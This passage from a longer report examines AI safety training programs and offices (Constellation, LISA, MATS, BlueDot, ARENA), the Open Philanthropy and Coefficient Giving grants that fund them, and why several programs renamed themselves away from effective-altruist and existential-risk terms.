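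Of the eight people who run its research programs, three previously worked for MATS, ERA or Pivotal. Another came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and one spent seven years at Tesla.

Constellation began by hosting other people's programs but now has several of its own:

| Program | Length | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | People entering AI safety, each paired with a senior mentor |
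| Visiting Fellowship | 3 to 6 months | Researchers who already work full-time on AI safety |
| Generator Residency | 3 months | Generalists building projects that support the field |
| Founders Residency | 6 months | Three to six teams starting organizations |

It also helps run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Constellation's Founders Residency, which next runs from January to July 2027, provides desks, an adviser and introductions to funders, but no curriculum. Constellation expects most teams to have some money already. Applicants must supply references and show that they have tested their plan with people who know the area, "often through other programs or fellowships". A founder can therefore go from a course to a fellowship to this residency, with people from each stage recommending them for the next.

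### The Astra Fellowship

Astra is Constellation's closest equivalent to MATS. The cohort running from September 2026 to February 2027 has two streams. Fellows in the empirical stream do machine learning research on topics such as alignment, AI control and model evaluations, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The strategy and governance stream has more than 25 mentors, from organizations including Coefficient Giving. Fellows receive $8,400 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for computing.

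Constellation reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Much of this could be because the program selected people who were already likely to enter the field. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the office from the effects of the mentors and the stipend.

Constellation recruits for Astra both inside and outside the effective altruism movement. For the second round, USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) passed the announcement to computer science doctoral students at the University of Southern California. In 2026 Constellation also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. The tags on *Astra Fellowship*, a listing on the movement's main website, include "Direct/increased engagement with EA", though the website's operators may have added that one.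 Fellows recruited from either group would work on the same floors.

### LISA grows out of the MATS office in London

LISA's predecessor was the Moorgate office where Cunningham worked. It housed MATS fellows who were continuing their research after Berkeley, and ARENA's second run took place there at the same time. London suited both programs partly because foreign fellows could get a visa to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, but could usually visit the United States for only three.

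LISA opened in September 2023. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, published the following February, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that policymakers were within half an hour's travel. They also thought there were too few jobs for people finishing programs like MATS. Researchers without an employer needed somewhere to work, colleagues to question their ideas, and sometimes a legal entity to receive their grants.

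People from MATS did much of the founding. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, who ran MATS, were co-founders and unpaid directors. The operations director, Mike Brozowski, had managed MATS's business operations in London, and the operations lead had also worked for the program there. The research director, James Fox, was finishing a computer science PhD at Oxford. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants paid for the first six months.

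LISA's first tenants were Apollo Research, Leap Labs, BlueDot, ARENA and the MATS extension. LISA then moved to Old Street. By early 2025 the programs based there also included Pivotal, LASR Labs, the PIBBSS Fellowship and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organizations. LISA said its individual researchers were affiliated with more than 50 other organizations and universities.

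In its appeal for funds, LISA estimated that basic running costs for an office with room for 120 researchers would be $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher. That is less than two months of the stipend MATS now offers, so even a small increase in a researcher's output could justify the cost. But LISA charged most long-term residents, and one MATS fellow complained that the fees kept people away and made the office less useful to everyone else.

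Fox and colleagues planned to choose members based on their agreement with LISA's mission, their research ability and their "cultural fit". Two LISA directors made the decisions with an advisory board of leaders from tenant organizations, including Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot and Callum McDougall of ARENA. They could ask for references from MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or employers. LISA wrote on an early membership page that the office should keep a "mission-aligned identity" while the community around it became more diverse.

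"Cultural fit" could easily mean favoring people who already talk and think like the current tenants. Fox and colleagues saw some of this danger and promised to support varied research, guard against groupthink and look for humility and curiosity. References from a PhD supervisor also gave academics who knew nobody in AI safety a way in. Still, applicants the tenants already knew and liked must have had an easier time.

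LISA has since become a charity with six trustees. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists a senior barrister as chair. Kidd is still a trustee, as is Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR AI.

FAR AI has a smaller office in Berkeley called FAR Labs. Some MATS fellows have used it during their extension and attended its talks.

### Ratings and surveys of the offices

After ARENA 5.0 in 2025, participants gave an average of 9.6 out of 10 when asked how much being in person at LISA had contributed to their experience, up from 8.9 for ARENA 4.0. The question combined being in person with being at LISA, so someone who loved learning alongside 27 other people could give a 10 even if the building didn't matter to them. Participants also gave ARENA 9.3 for teaching and 9.5 for logistics, so they may have been rating everything generously. The rise from 8.9 could reflect different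 participants or the housing, which ARENA had improved between the two runs.

In the survey's open-ended answers, 13 of the 23 people who named the most valuable thing they had gained mentioned machine learning skills, and nine mentioned meeting talented, like-minded people. Several comments elsewhere in the survey praised LISA's talks or conversations with its other users. The office seems to have mattered to participants, though less than the teaching.

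MATS collected some data on which offices fellows chose and how often they used them. For the April to July 2024 extension, 45% of the 36 fellows chose LISA, 11% chose FAR Labs and the rest worked remotely. In London, 58% came in regularly, 25% came less often, and 17% signed up but came rarely or never. These percentages would fit seven, three and two people out of 12, so the sample may have been very small.

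Five months later, MATS heard from 18 of the fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to do safety work at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and then did.

MATS did not report these outcomes separately for each office, so the data can't show whether fellows at LISA did better than those at home. Separate figures could still mislead, because people often worked remotely for visa or family reasons, which could also limit the jobs they could take. An office with more suitable applicants than desks could run a fairer test by assigning the desks by lottery. A year later, it could compare the jobs and research of applicants who got desks with those of applicants who didn't.

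### Do offices pass on a culture?

Testimonials are better evidence of what people talk about in these offices. McDougall said that talks and discussions at the shared London office helped ARENA participants develop their own views on alignment. One participant in 2025 had read a lot about "rationality and safety stuff" before coming, and felt that this environment "supercharged" it. Fellows also told MATS that they had learned the field's "language and culture" during the main program.

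This supports the view that offices can draw newcomers into the movement's networks however they were recruited. Some events at LISA have explicit ties to effective altruism. In 2026 it hosted Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, for a conversation about AI safety, and more than 120 people signed up. The interviewer was a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. LISA's calendar also lists a session for people who had just attended an effective altruism conference, alongside BlueDot hackathons and a technical talk on AI control.

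However, many people in the offices now don't work for effective altruist organizations. Constellation hosts staff from AI companies and governments, and invites senior decision-makers to learn about AI risks. A British civil servant regularly worked from LISA. Because so many employers are represented, a fellow can find a job or a collaborator without depending on a small circle of effective altruists.

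But it is hard to tell from someone's employer how they came to the field. Members of Astra's first cohort now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and would count as company or government staff if they came back to visit. The civil servant went to LISA to talk to AI safety researchers, so the researchers may have influenced the government more than it influenced them. Neither office publishes what share of its users come from companies or government, or how many of those users had earlier ties to effective altruism.

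Company staff can also pass on their own norms. A fellow who eats lunch with Anthropic researchers every day will learn which problems Anthropic wants solved and may choose a project accordingly. That fellow would join a professional network that effective altruists helped build, perhaps without discussing which causes deserve priority.

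## 2021 to 2026: what grant records show about who pays

Participants rarely pay the costs of these programs, which include desks in London, flights to Berkeley and months of stipends. As far as published grants show, most of the money since 2021 has come from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It posts many of its grants online with the amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. MATS has the longest series of these records, which are easy to misread.

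### Fourteen entries for one program

Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first MATS cohort in November 2021, during the trial with Evan Hubinger. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, dates a first grant of $250,000 to 2019 and says MATS was then a side project of students affiliated with SERI. But SERI only launched in May 2020, so the year is probably wrong. Berger may have included some of the support Open Philanthropy gave in May 2021, which could also explain the larger amount.

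Another entry, for $457,380 from Open Philanthropy to Conjecture, doesn't identify the cohort it funded. The grant was for a London extension of a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy later gave Conjecture $245,000 to do the same for the third cohort and described that grant as following support from October 2022, which was almost certainly the $457,380. The second cohort had finished its Berkeley research in mid-September 2022, and the third didn't arrive until January, so the $457,380 must have been for the second.

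Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* both cover the sixth and seventh cohorts, in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. The money went to two organizations because MATS was becoming an independent charity at the time.

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, keeps its own list of grants. The entry *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* describes a grant that let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research. The entries *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* and *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* describe money for projects by the winter 2024–25 cohort.

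Open Philanthropy recommended every grant in this table. The fifth column shows which of its programs was responsible, either AI or "capacity building", the funder's term for field-building.

| Date | For | Recipient | Amount | Program | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | BERI | $195,000 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Second cohort | BERI | $1,008,127 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
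| October 2022 | London extension, second cohort | Conjecture | $457,380 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | BERI | $2,047,268 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Third cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | London extension, third cohort | Conjecture | $245,000 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Fourth cohort | BERI | $428,942 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
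| 2023 | Fourth cohort | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | Winter 2023–24 cohort | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | Sixth and seventh cohorts | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Capacity building | Open Philanthropy |
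| October 2024 | Extension for up to ten people | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | AI | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | Research expenses | MATS Research | $660,000 | AI | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | Research projects | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Capacity building | Good Ventures |

These entries add up to about $17.3 million, which is a minimum, since there may be other grants.

Searching only for grants to MATS Research, the program's legal name, turns up $6.4 million and misses another $11 million that BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture received on the program's behalf. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* is the same grant as the June 2024 one, so adding the two lists together would count its $3.4 million twice.

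The grant amounts are also a poor measure of what each cohort cost. Open Philanthropy gave almost $3.6 million for the third cohort's main program, or about $60,000 for each of the 60 or so scholars Ryan Kidd remembers having money for. It gave less than $1.7 million for the fourth, or about $28,000 for each of 60 scholars. Costs per scholar probably didn't halve in six months, so MATS may have had money left over from the third cohort, or other donors may have paid the difference.

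### The other programs

Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* and Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* describe general support, which a grantee can largely spend as it sees fit. LISA received the same kind of grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. Other grants are for specific activities, such as the two fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance described in Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists several smaller programs that received money in spring 2025.

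| Program | Date | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | June 2023 | £300,000 (about $389,000) | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot | July 2023 | £1,220,321 (about $1.5 million) | Good Ventures |
| BlueDot | August 2024 | £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| BlueDot | June 2025 | $25,649,888 over three years | Good Ventures |
| ARENA | 2023 or earlier | $18,800 | Open Philanthropy |
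| ARENA | November 2023 | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
| ARENA | July 2024 | £245,895 (about $318,000) | Open Philanthropy |
| ARENA | January 2025 | £817,200 (about $1 million) | Open Philanthropy |
| Pivotal | Probably 2024 or 2025 | £686,000 (about $866,000) | Open Philanthropy |
| ERA | 2025 | £1,876,458 (about $2.3 million) | Open Philanthropy |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 (about $1.6 million) | Open Philanthropy |
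| PIBBSS summer fellowship | April 2025 | $1,686,290 | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative summer fellowship | May 2025 | $350,000 | Good Ventures |
| University of Chicago existential-risk fellowship | May 2025 | $244,728 | Good Ventures |
| ML for Good | June 2025 | $954,911 | Good Ventures |

BlueDot's 2025 grant is larger than all the other known amounts in this table combined, and larger than all 14 entries for MATS. Only the $50 million that Coefficient Giving later promised to Kairos, which supports campus groups and runs SPAR, is larger.

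Published amounts can change after the award. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* copies a version of ARENA's January 2025 entry in which Open Philanthropy had raised the amount to £845,790. By February 2025, Open Philanthropy had cut BlueDot's 2024 grant to $2,468,511, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The new figure is almost exactly half the old one, so the funder may have dropped the second of the grant's two years, but it gives no reason.

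### Who gave BlueDot $71 million?

BlueDot Impact reports raising $71 million in total, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. Each yearly figure closely matches a single Open Philanthropy grant, so Open Philanthropy probably provided nearly all the money BlueDot raised in those two years.

Open Philanthropy probably also provided BlueDot's seed grant. It described its June 2023 grant as following support from June 2022, two months before the founders set up BlueDot. Jamie Bernardi has written that an unnamed philanthropic foundation provided the seed grant, and Open Philanthropy fits the description and the date.

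When BlueDot Impact had trained just over 5,000 people, it described itself as having raised $35 million in total. The four published grants total $32.6 million as first announced, or $30 million after the 2024 grant was reduced. The 2022 grant and a few smaller donors could easily account for the rest.

BlueDot must have raised the other $36 million since then, but it doesn't say who gave it. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate, because it supported BlueDot every year from 2022 to 2025, was making much larger grants by 2026, and trusted BlueDot enough to evaluate career grants with it that May. The money could also have come from a new donor. Published grants therefore account for a little under half of the $71 million, and Coefficient Giving's share could be anywhere from that to nearly all of it.

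BlueDot has also given away $12.6 million in grants. Anyone adding up the funding for AI safety training could therefore count the same money twice, first when Coefficient Giving grants it to BlueDot and again when BlueDot grants it to a person changing careers. The $71 million presumably includes money promised but not yet paid, since the 2025 grant runs for three years.

### What a place at ARENA costs

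ARENA's fourth run, in autumn 2024, had 33 participants. If the July 2024 grant of £245,895 paid for that run and nothing else, it came to about £7,450 per person:

£245,895 ÷ 33 ≈ £7,450

That would have to cover five weeks of teaching along with travel, housing and food, so it seems low for London. ARENA may have had other income or money left from the November 2023 grant.

The same calculation for 2025 depends heavily on what the grant covered. ARENA held two runs that year, with 28 and 27 participants. If the £845,790 covered only those runs, it came to about £15,400 per person. If it also covered the 29 people who came in January and February 2026, the figure falls to about £10,100. Both figures overstate the cost of teaching each participant, because ARENA also spends money on exercises that thousands of people use free online.

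However, ARENA works from LISA, which has its own grant from the same funder. If that grant keeps rents down, the grant records list part of the cost of an ARENA place under LISA's name.

### FTX and the smaller donors

For most of 2022, organizers could approach a second large funder, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which had begun making grants early that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned that week, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Recipients also had to worry that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand back money they had already received.

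FTX's collapse seems to have done little direct damage to the largest training programs. Kidd says MATS never took FTX money, and Open Philanthropy made grants for MATS's third cohort in the month FTX collapsed. BlueDot also already had Open Philanthropy's support. People finishing a program were more vulnerable, since an important source of money for independent research was gone. Organizers who might have used one large funder as leverage with another now had little choice but to ask Open Philanthropy.

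The Future Fund had influenced some careers in its short life. In 2023, Asya Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, as she describes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Seven named the Future Fund as one of the four main influences on their careers, and six named MATS.

The Long-Term Future Fund has had most of its influence through much smaller grants. It paid for CHERI's first students in 2021, and in 2022 it gave Marius Hobbhahn a grant to do safety research alongside a PhD in machine learning. Hobbhahn then paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research. Open Philanthropy's database would show only the MATS part of this history.

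It would also omit the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and individual donors such as podcast host Nathan Labenz, who has given to MATS. Individuals don't have to announce their gifts, so a list of published grants will make a program look more dependent on institutional funders than it is.

Coefficient Giving's grants may now include money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. AI companies and governments now also fund their own fellowships.

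One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* predicts that donors from Anthropic will give much more to AI safety "very soon", and that good people and projects will then be scarcer than money. If that happens, the new money will be hard to classify, because it will come from an AI company's success but some of the donors may be effective altruists.

### Training moves to the community-growth team

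Open Philanthropy's AI program funded the first three MATS cohorts and gave ARENA its first grant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy split its funding for the fourth MATS cohort between two programs. It filed BERI's share under risks from advanced AI and AI Safety Support's share under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Most training grants since then have come from the second program, now called capacity building. The exceptions in late 2024 mainly paid for research by people already in MATS.

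Open Philanthropy notes that its capacity-building team used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". So shortly after the FTX collapse, when many programs had reason to distance themselves from effective altruism, funding for training moved to a team that was originally set up to grow the movement.

This could mean that the funder had come to see MATS and ARENA as ways of growing effective altruism. A more ordinary explanation is that the team's job had changed, and its name with it. It made sense for this team to handle training grants because it knew how to judge courses and fellowships, while the AI program's staff knew how to judge research.

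The two purposes have never fully separated, though. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that pays for research fellowships, career changes and field-building, including projects that "strengthen the effective altruism movement and other networks". A program can receive money from this fund without trying to recruit people to effective altruism, but recruiting them would also serve one of the fund's goals.

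### Why the funder pays for training

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff made up about a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity for AI. The team's largest grantees included MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and LISA.

Her argument begins with a person who could either do useful work or spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do it for life. The second choice nearly doubles their lifetime impact, because two people now work on the problem and the first has lost almost no time. She says this depends on how good the person's own work would have been and on whether people can be persuaded. If it takes five years to persuade one friend, the argument is much weaker.

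Bergal thinks persuasion is often quite easy, and cites the survey as evidence. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% of respondents named at least one program or organization her team was funding. She had split her time equally between technical AI safety grants and capacity building since 2021, then switched fully to capacity building because she thought it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She thinks the gap is smaller now because there are better technical projects to fund.

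The survey supports her case much better for some grantees than for others. University groups and 80,000 Hours did well, but only six of the 329 people named MATS, five named the online version of the Cambridge reading course, and seven named Redwood's bootcamps. These programs were one to three years old and some had taught very few people, so the low numbers don't show that they failed. With so few mentions, the survey provides little evidence about whether the training programs deserved their money.

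The team surveyed only people who had entered the field or looked likely to, so it couldn't learn how many others took a course and went back to their old jobs. A respondent who credits a university group might also have found the field without it. Bergal supplements the survey with career stories she collected from people whose work she thinks highly of, a sample with even stronger selection bias.

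Berger makes a different argument. He thinks the benefits of early grants compound, especially in AI safety, which very few philanthropists took seriously when his organization began funding it. He also says many of its most important grantees didn't look important at first. His main example is MATS, which had no permanent full-time staff for its first cohort. He says that in early 2025 his technical team found that shortages of money and talent, rather than of useful research directions, had become the main limits on AI safety research.

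MATS is a good example of a program that grew large after a small early grant, but Berger picked it knowing how it had turned out. A fair test of the strategy would also count early grants that failed. He is also not a neutral judge of MATS, because his wife joined it as a research manager in December 2025, which he discloses in a footnote to the letter.

### Does the money buy influence?

Kidd says MATS chooses its mentors without consulting its main funder. Berger says he wants to avoid treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out a funder's plan. General support fits that aim because it lets a grantee such as BlueDot move its headquarters or start a new course without asking permission for each decision.

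But BlueDot will probably want another grant when its current one ends in 2028, and it knows what kinds of projects Coefficient Giving likes. The funder's capacity-building team gives examples in its request for proposals. Bergal tells readers not to rely too heavily on such examples and to form their own views. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone whose salary depends on the next application.

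The funder and its grantees also work closely together. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists three of the funder's staff as mentors, including Jake Mendel, who makes grants for technical research. A fellow in that stream can learn how a grantmaker thinks and may later apply to the same grantmaker for money. Bergal used her post to look for a new chief executive for Constellation and early hires for Kairos, and offered to talk to people who were unsure about applying. Grantees may well welcome this help, but a funder that helps find an organization's leader has a good deal of influence over that organization, even without commenting on its syllabus.

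Funders' power is clearest when they decline or stop funding something. Open Philanthropy considered supporting AI Safety Camp, a long-running program in which beginners join research teams, but did not. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum claimed that funding the camp would be "political suicide" because of public positions taken by one of its leaders. Eli Rose, who leads Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, replied that the leadership's involvement in protests against AI had played no part in the decision. Rose is in the best position to know, though the funder also has an interest in denying that the protests mattered. Other organizers who read the exchange might avoid protests anyway, in which case the funder would have influenced them unintentionally.

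Open Philanthropy has also ended its support for some groups with an "exit grant". It gave FABRIC, which runs summer camps for talented teenagers, an exit grant of $582,000 to cover about a year of operations. A year is a reasonable amount of time to find new donors if any exist, but a program that has only ever had one large funder may just use it to close down.

Coefficient Giving has much more control over which programs exist, how fast they grow and who leads them than over what fellows believe. It can also change the field just by making programs bigger. A course with $25 million can advertise to people a Cambridge student group could never have reached, and most of them have probably never been to an effective altruist meeting.

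## 2022 to 2026: programs drop effective altruist and existential-risk names

In 2022, people who wanted to research existential risk could apply to CHERI in Switzerland, CERI in Cambridge or SERI MATS in Berkeley. None of these fellowships still uses its old name, so newcomers from outside the effective altruism movement see different names from the ones the founders chose.

| Old name | New name | When | Reason given |
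|---|---|---|---|
| CERI Fellowship | ERA (Existential Risk Alliance) | December 2022 | Too many similar acronyms, a chance to reach other applicants, freedom to run elsewhere |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | AI Safety Fundamentals | Between January and October 2023 | None found |
| SERI MATS | MATS | Between April and October 2023 | None found |
| CHERI | Pivotal Research | Spring 2024 | Projects outside Switzerland |
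| AI Safety Fundamentals | BlueDot Impact | Probably early 2025 | Easier navigation, less technical work, clearer identity |
| Existential Risk Alliance | ERA | Probably by 2025 | None found |
| Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | November 2025 | Not established |
| ML Alignment & Theory Scholars | Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security | Around early 2026 | None found |

Four of the old names referred to existential risk, but none contained the words "effective altruism". The programs acknowledged the movement mostly in descriptions of their parent groups, such as EA Cambridge, so those descriptions matter as much as the names.

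### The reasons leaders gave

ERA gave the fullest explanation, in a post of December 13, 2022. It listed five groups with nearly identical names (CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI) and said it was tired of explaining which one it was. It also thought a new name might reach "a different subset of our target demographic", without saying who these people were. One reader would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, which they thought effective altruists tend to underrate. ERA replied that it wanted to be free to run a similar program elsewhere. Another reason for the change was that CERI was continuing as a student group under the old name.

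Pivotal Research said it changed its name because its operations were no longer confined to projects in Switzerland. That explains why it dropped "Swiss", but not why it dropped "existential risk". The announcement refers instead to global catastrophic risks, a broader term that includes disasters humanity would survive. One commenter pretended to be shocked that effective altruism now had two organizations called Blue Dot and two called Pivotal, none of them with "effective", "institute" or "initiative" in its name.

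BlueDot's change took longer. In 2022 Dewi Erwan wrote under BlueDot Impact's founding announcement that the course names were its more public brands, though this might change. BlueDot later moved all its courses to one website. BlueDot Impact explained that separate sites had divided its technical staff's time, that many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and that a single name would make the shared mission clearer. It wrote that it had "grown to train 3,500 people", the figure it gives for 2024 in its timeline, so the move probably came in early 2025. (The wording also suggests that 3,500 is a running total and not the number for one year.)

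BlueDot advertised its course for early 2023 as AGI Safety Fundamentals, but by October 2023 MATS was calling it "AI Safety Fundamentals" when it told applicants to take the course first. In the same call for applications, MATS described itself as "previously SERI MATS" and gave no reason for the change.

Open Philanthropy also changed its name, but its old name referred to neither effective altruism nor existential risk.

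### Same letters, different words

In October 2022, MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant record, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, gives the name as "Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars".

In their retrospective on the summer 2023 cohort, Rocket and colleagues called MATS "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", with an ampersand that the earlier name lacked. The new name was more accurate because it no longer implied that all scholars worked on theory, and by then most were running experiments. Open Philanthropy used the new name in June 2024, and it was still on MATS's donation page in December 2025.

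By March 2026, MATS was describing its fields as "AI alignment, transparency, and security". *MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis from May 2026, expands the acronym to "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". MATS uses the same three nouns on its home page and donation page but doesn't spell out the acronym there, so it may now treat "MATS" as a name rather than an acronym.

The new words fit a program with tracks in policy, biosecurity and computer security better than "theory" did, but they were also chosen partly to fit the acronym MATS. "Transparency" is used in place of "interpretability", which has a similar meaning in this field, and "security" replaced "scholars", whom MATS now calls fellows. The new name is therefore only limited evidence of the program's strategy.

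MATS made other changes to its donation page. In December 2025 it promised scholars contact with "the Berkeley alignment research community", and by September 2026 it promised fellows contact with "the AI research community". Both versions still describe reducing risks from unaligned AI as "the world's most urgent and talent-constrained problem". This closely resembles how effective altruists compare causes, though someone who had never heard of the movement could also believe it.

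### How the programs describe their origins

BlueDot's account of its beginnings has changed more than once. In its 2022 announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said its founders were the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of the courses. It did not name EA Cambridge, though many forum readers would have known of the connection. In a later call for applications, which closed on January 5, 2023, BlueDot said it had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism".

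As of 2026, BlueDot Impact writes on its *About us* page that it "started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge". In its profile on the job site Impactpool, it describes "a handful of us at Cambridge" who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find where to start. It doesn't mention EA Cambridge in either place.

The newer account is true but omits that Erwan organized the 2021 course as part of EA Cambridge. A reader who sees "the University of Cambridge" could easily assume that the university ran or approved the groups.

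In its October 2022 call, MATS named five organizations behind it, including the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid the scholars' stipends. On its 2026 home page, MATS calls itself "an independent research and educational seminar program" and does not describe its founding. SERI's name still appears in a few places, such as the alumni testimonials in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. A staff profile, MATS's *Ryan Kidd*, also mentions Kidd's independent alignment research for SERI.

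Pivotal's description changed on the EA Forum, the movement's own website. The older entry, *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, begins by calling CHERI "a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland". The newer entry begins by describing Pivotal as an organization working on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. Tobias Häberli, Pivotal's co-director, last edited the newer entry on April 4, 2024, around the time of the renaming, so he probably wrote or approved its opening.

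Constellation kept its name when it stopped describing itself as a longtermist office. No explanation from its leaders for the change has turned up. A list of renamed organizations will therefore miss some of the shift away from the movement's vocabulary.

### FTX, separation, subject and audience

ERA was probably not in a hurry to shed its effective altruist associations when it changed its name, although it announced the new name in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. It kept "Existential Risk" in its full name and said its mission was to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. In July 2023, nandini still described its purpose as growing existential-risk research.

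FTX's collapse explains BlueDot's name change even less well. Erwan had been considering new names since summer 2021, and the founders set up BlueDot Impact three months before the collapse. On November 30, 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Hear This Idea introduced him as the former executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. BlueDot's call for applications, which openly mentioned effective altruism, ran until January. If the scandal led BlueDot to stop mentioning EA Cambridge, it did not do so immediately.

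Effective altruists had also been choosing neutral names for years. Those who helped launch SERI in 2020 and the Cambridge course in 2021 left the movement's name out of both. Outside the training programs, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*, an announcement from the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes how staff started with more than 600 ideas for a new name. They left out "suffering", although reducing it was their focus, because "academics and other non-EA audiences" tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism. The foundation changed its name before FTX collapsed, since MATS already listed CLR as a possible employer in October 2022.

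FTX could still have influenced the name changes. ERA's and Pivotal's renaming announcements don't mention it, but leaders who wanted to avoid an association with FTX would be unlikely to bring it up.

Separation from a parent organization explains several of the name changes better than the collapse of FTX does. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy still described MATS as SERI's program, but by October MATS had dropped the initiative's name. MATS also publishes a tax notice for 2023 from its new corporation, which suggests that it was setting up independently that year. A program leaving Stanford could hardly have kept "Stanford" in its name. Separation also fits the case of ERA, which left CERI's name to the student group. But separation from a university can't explain the change at BlueDot, which came out of a student group, or the new meaning of MATS's letters in 2026.

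The programs probably changed their names because their work had changed. BlueDot also needed a name that could cover both AI and biosecurity. Some programs, though, had narrowed their subject. ERA's fellows once worked on climate change and nuclear war as well as AI, so "existential risk" described a wider range of research than ERA now supports. ERA called its summer 2026 program the ERA:AI Fellowship and described its subject as "catastrophic risks from frontier AI systems". The program's listing still gives the organization's full name as Existential Risk Alliance, even though Open Philanthropy had written "now ERA" in its record of an earlier grant.

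Programs may also have wanted to appeal to governments and experienced professionals. For its early 2023 course, BlueDot was most interested in software engineers and technical students, and it explicitly welcomed "community builders", the movement's term for people who organize its groups. In 2026 BlueDot Impact describes its courses as training "for professionals worldwide" and mentions government policymakers among its alumni. A policymaker who has to justify a week's training to a manager would find it easier to cite the University of Cambridge than a student movement.

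The British and US governments also dropped "safety" from the names of AI bodies. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Technology secretary Peter Kyle told Axios (2025) that AI was something to "supercharge, not suppress" and that the government would concentrate on the most serious risks, including those to national security. By June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had renamed its AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reports that the institute wanted the new name to reflect goals that now include innovation and adoption.

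MATS began using "security" prominently after the British government did, and may have been following its lead, but MATS was also training people in computer security. Programs that mainly wanted to please governments would probably have dropped the word "safety". BlueDot still runs a course called *Technical AI Safety*, and MATS still says it wants to solve a talent shortage in "AI safety and security".

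Reaching new audiences therefore seems to have mattered more than the leaders suggested in their brief explanations, though the evidence is mostly indirect. ERA mentioned different applicants as a reason, and the Center on Long-Term Risk had reasoned similarly earlier. Wanting to reach new audiences would also explain why BlueDot names the university but not the student group, since neither a new legal entity nor a new subject required that omission.

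### Concealment or a better description?

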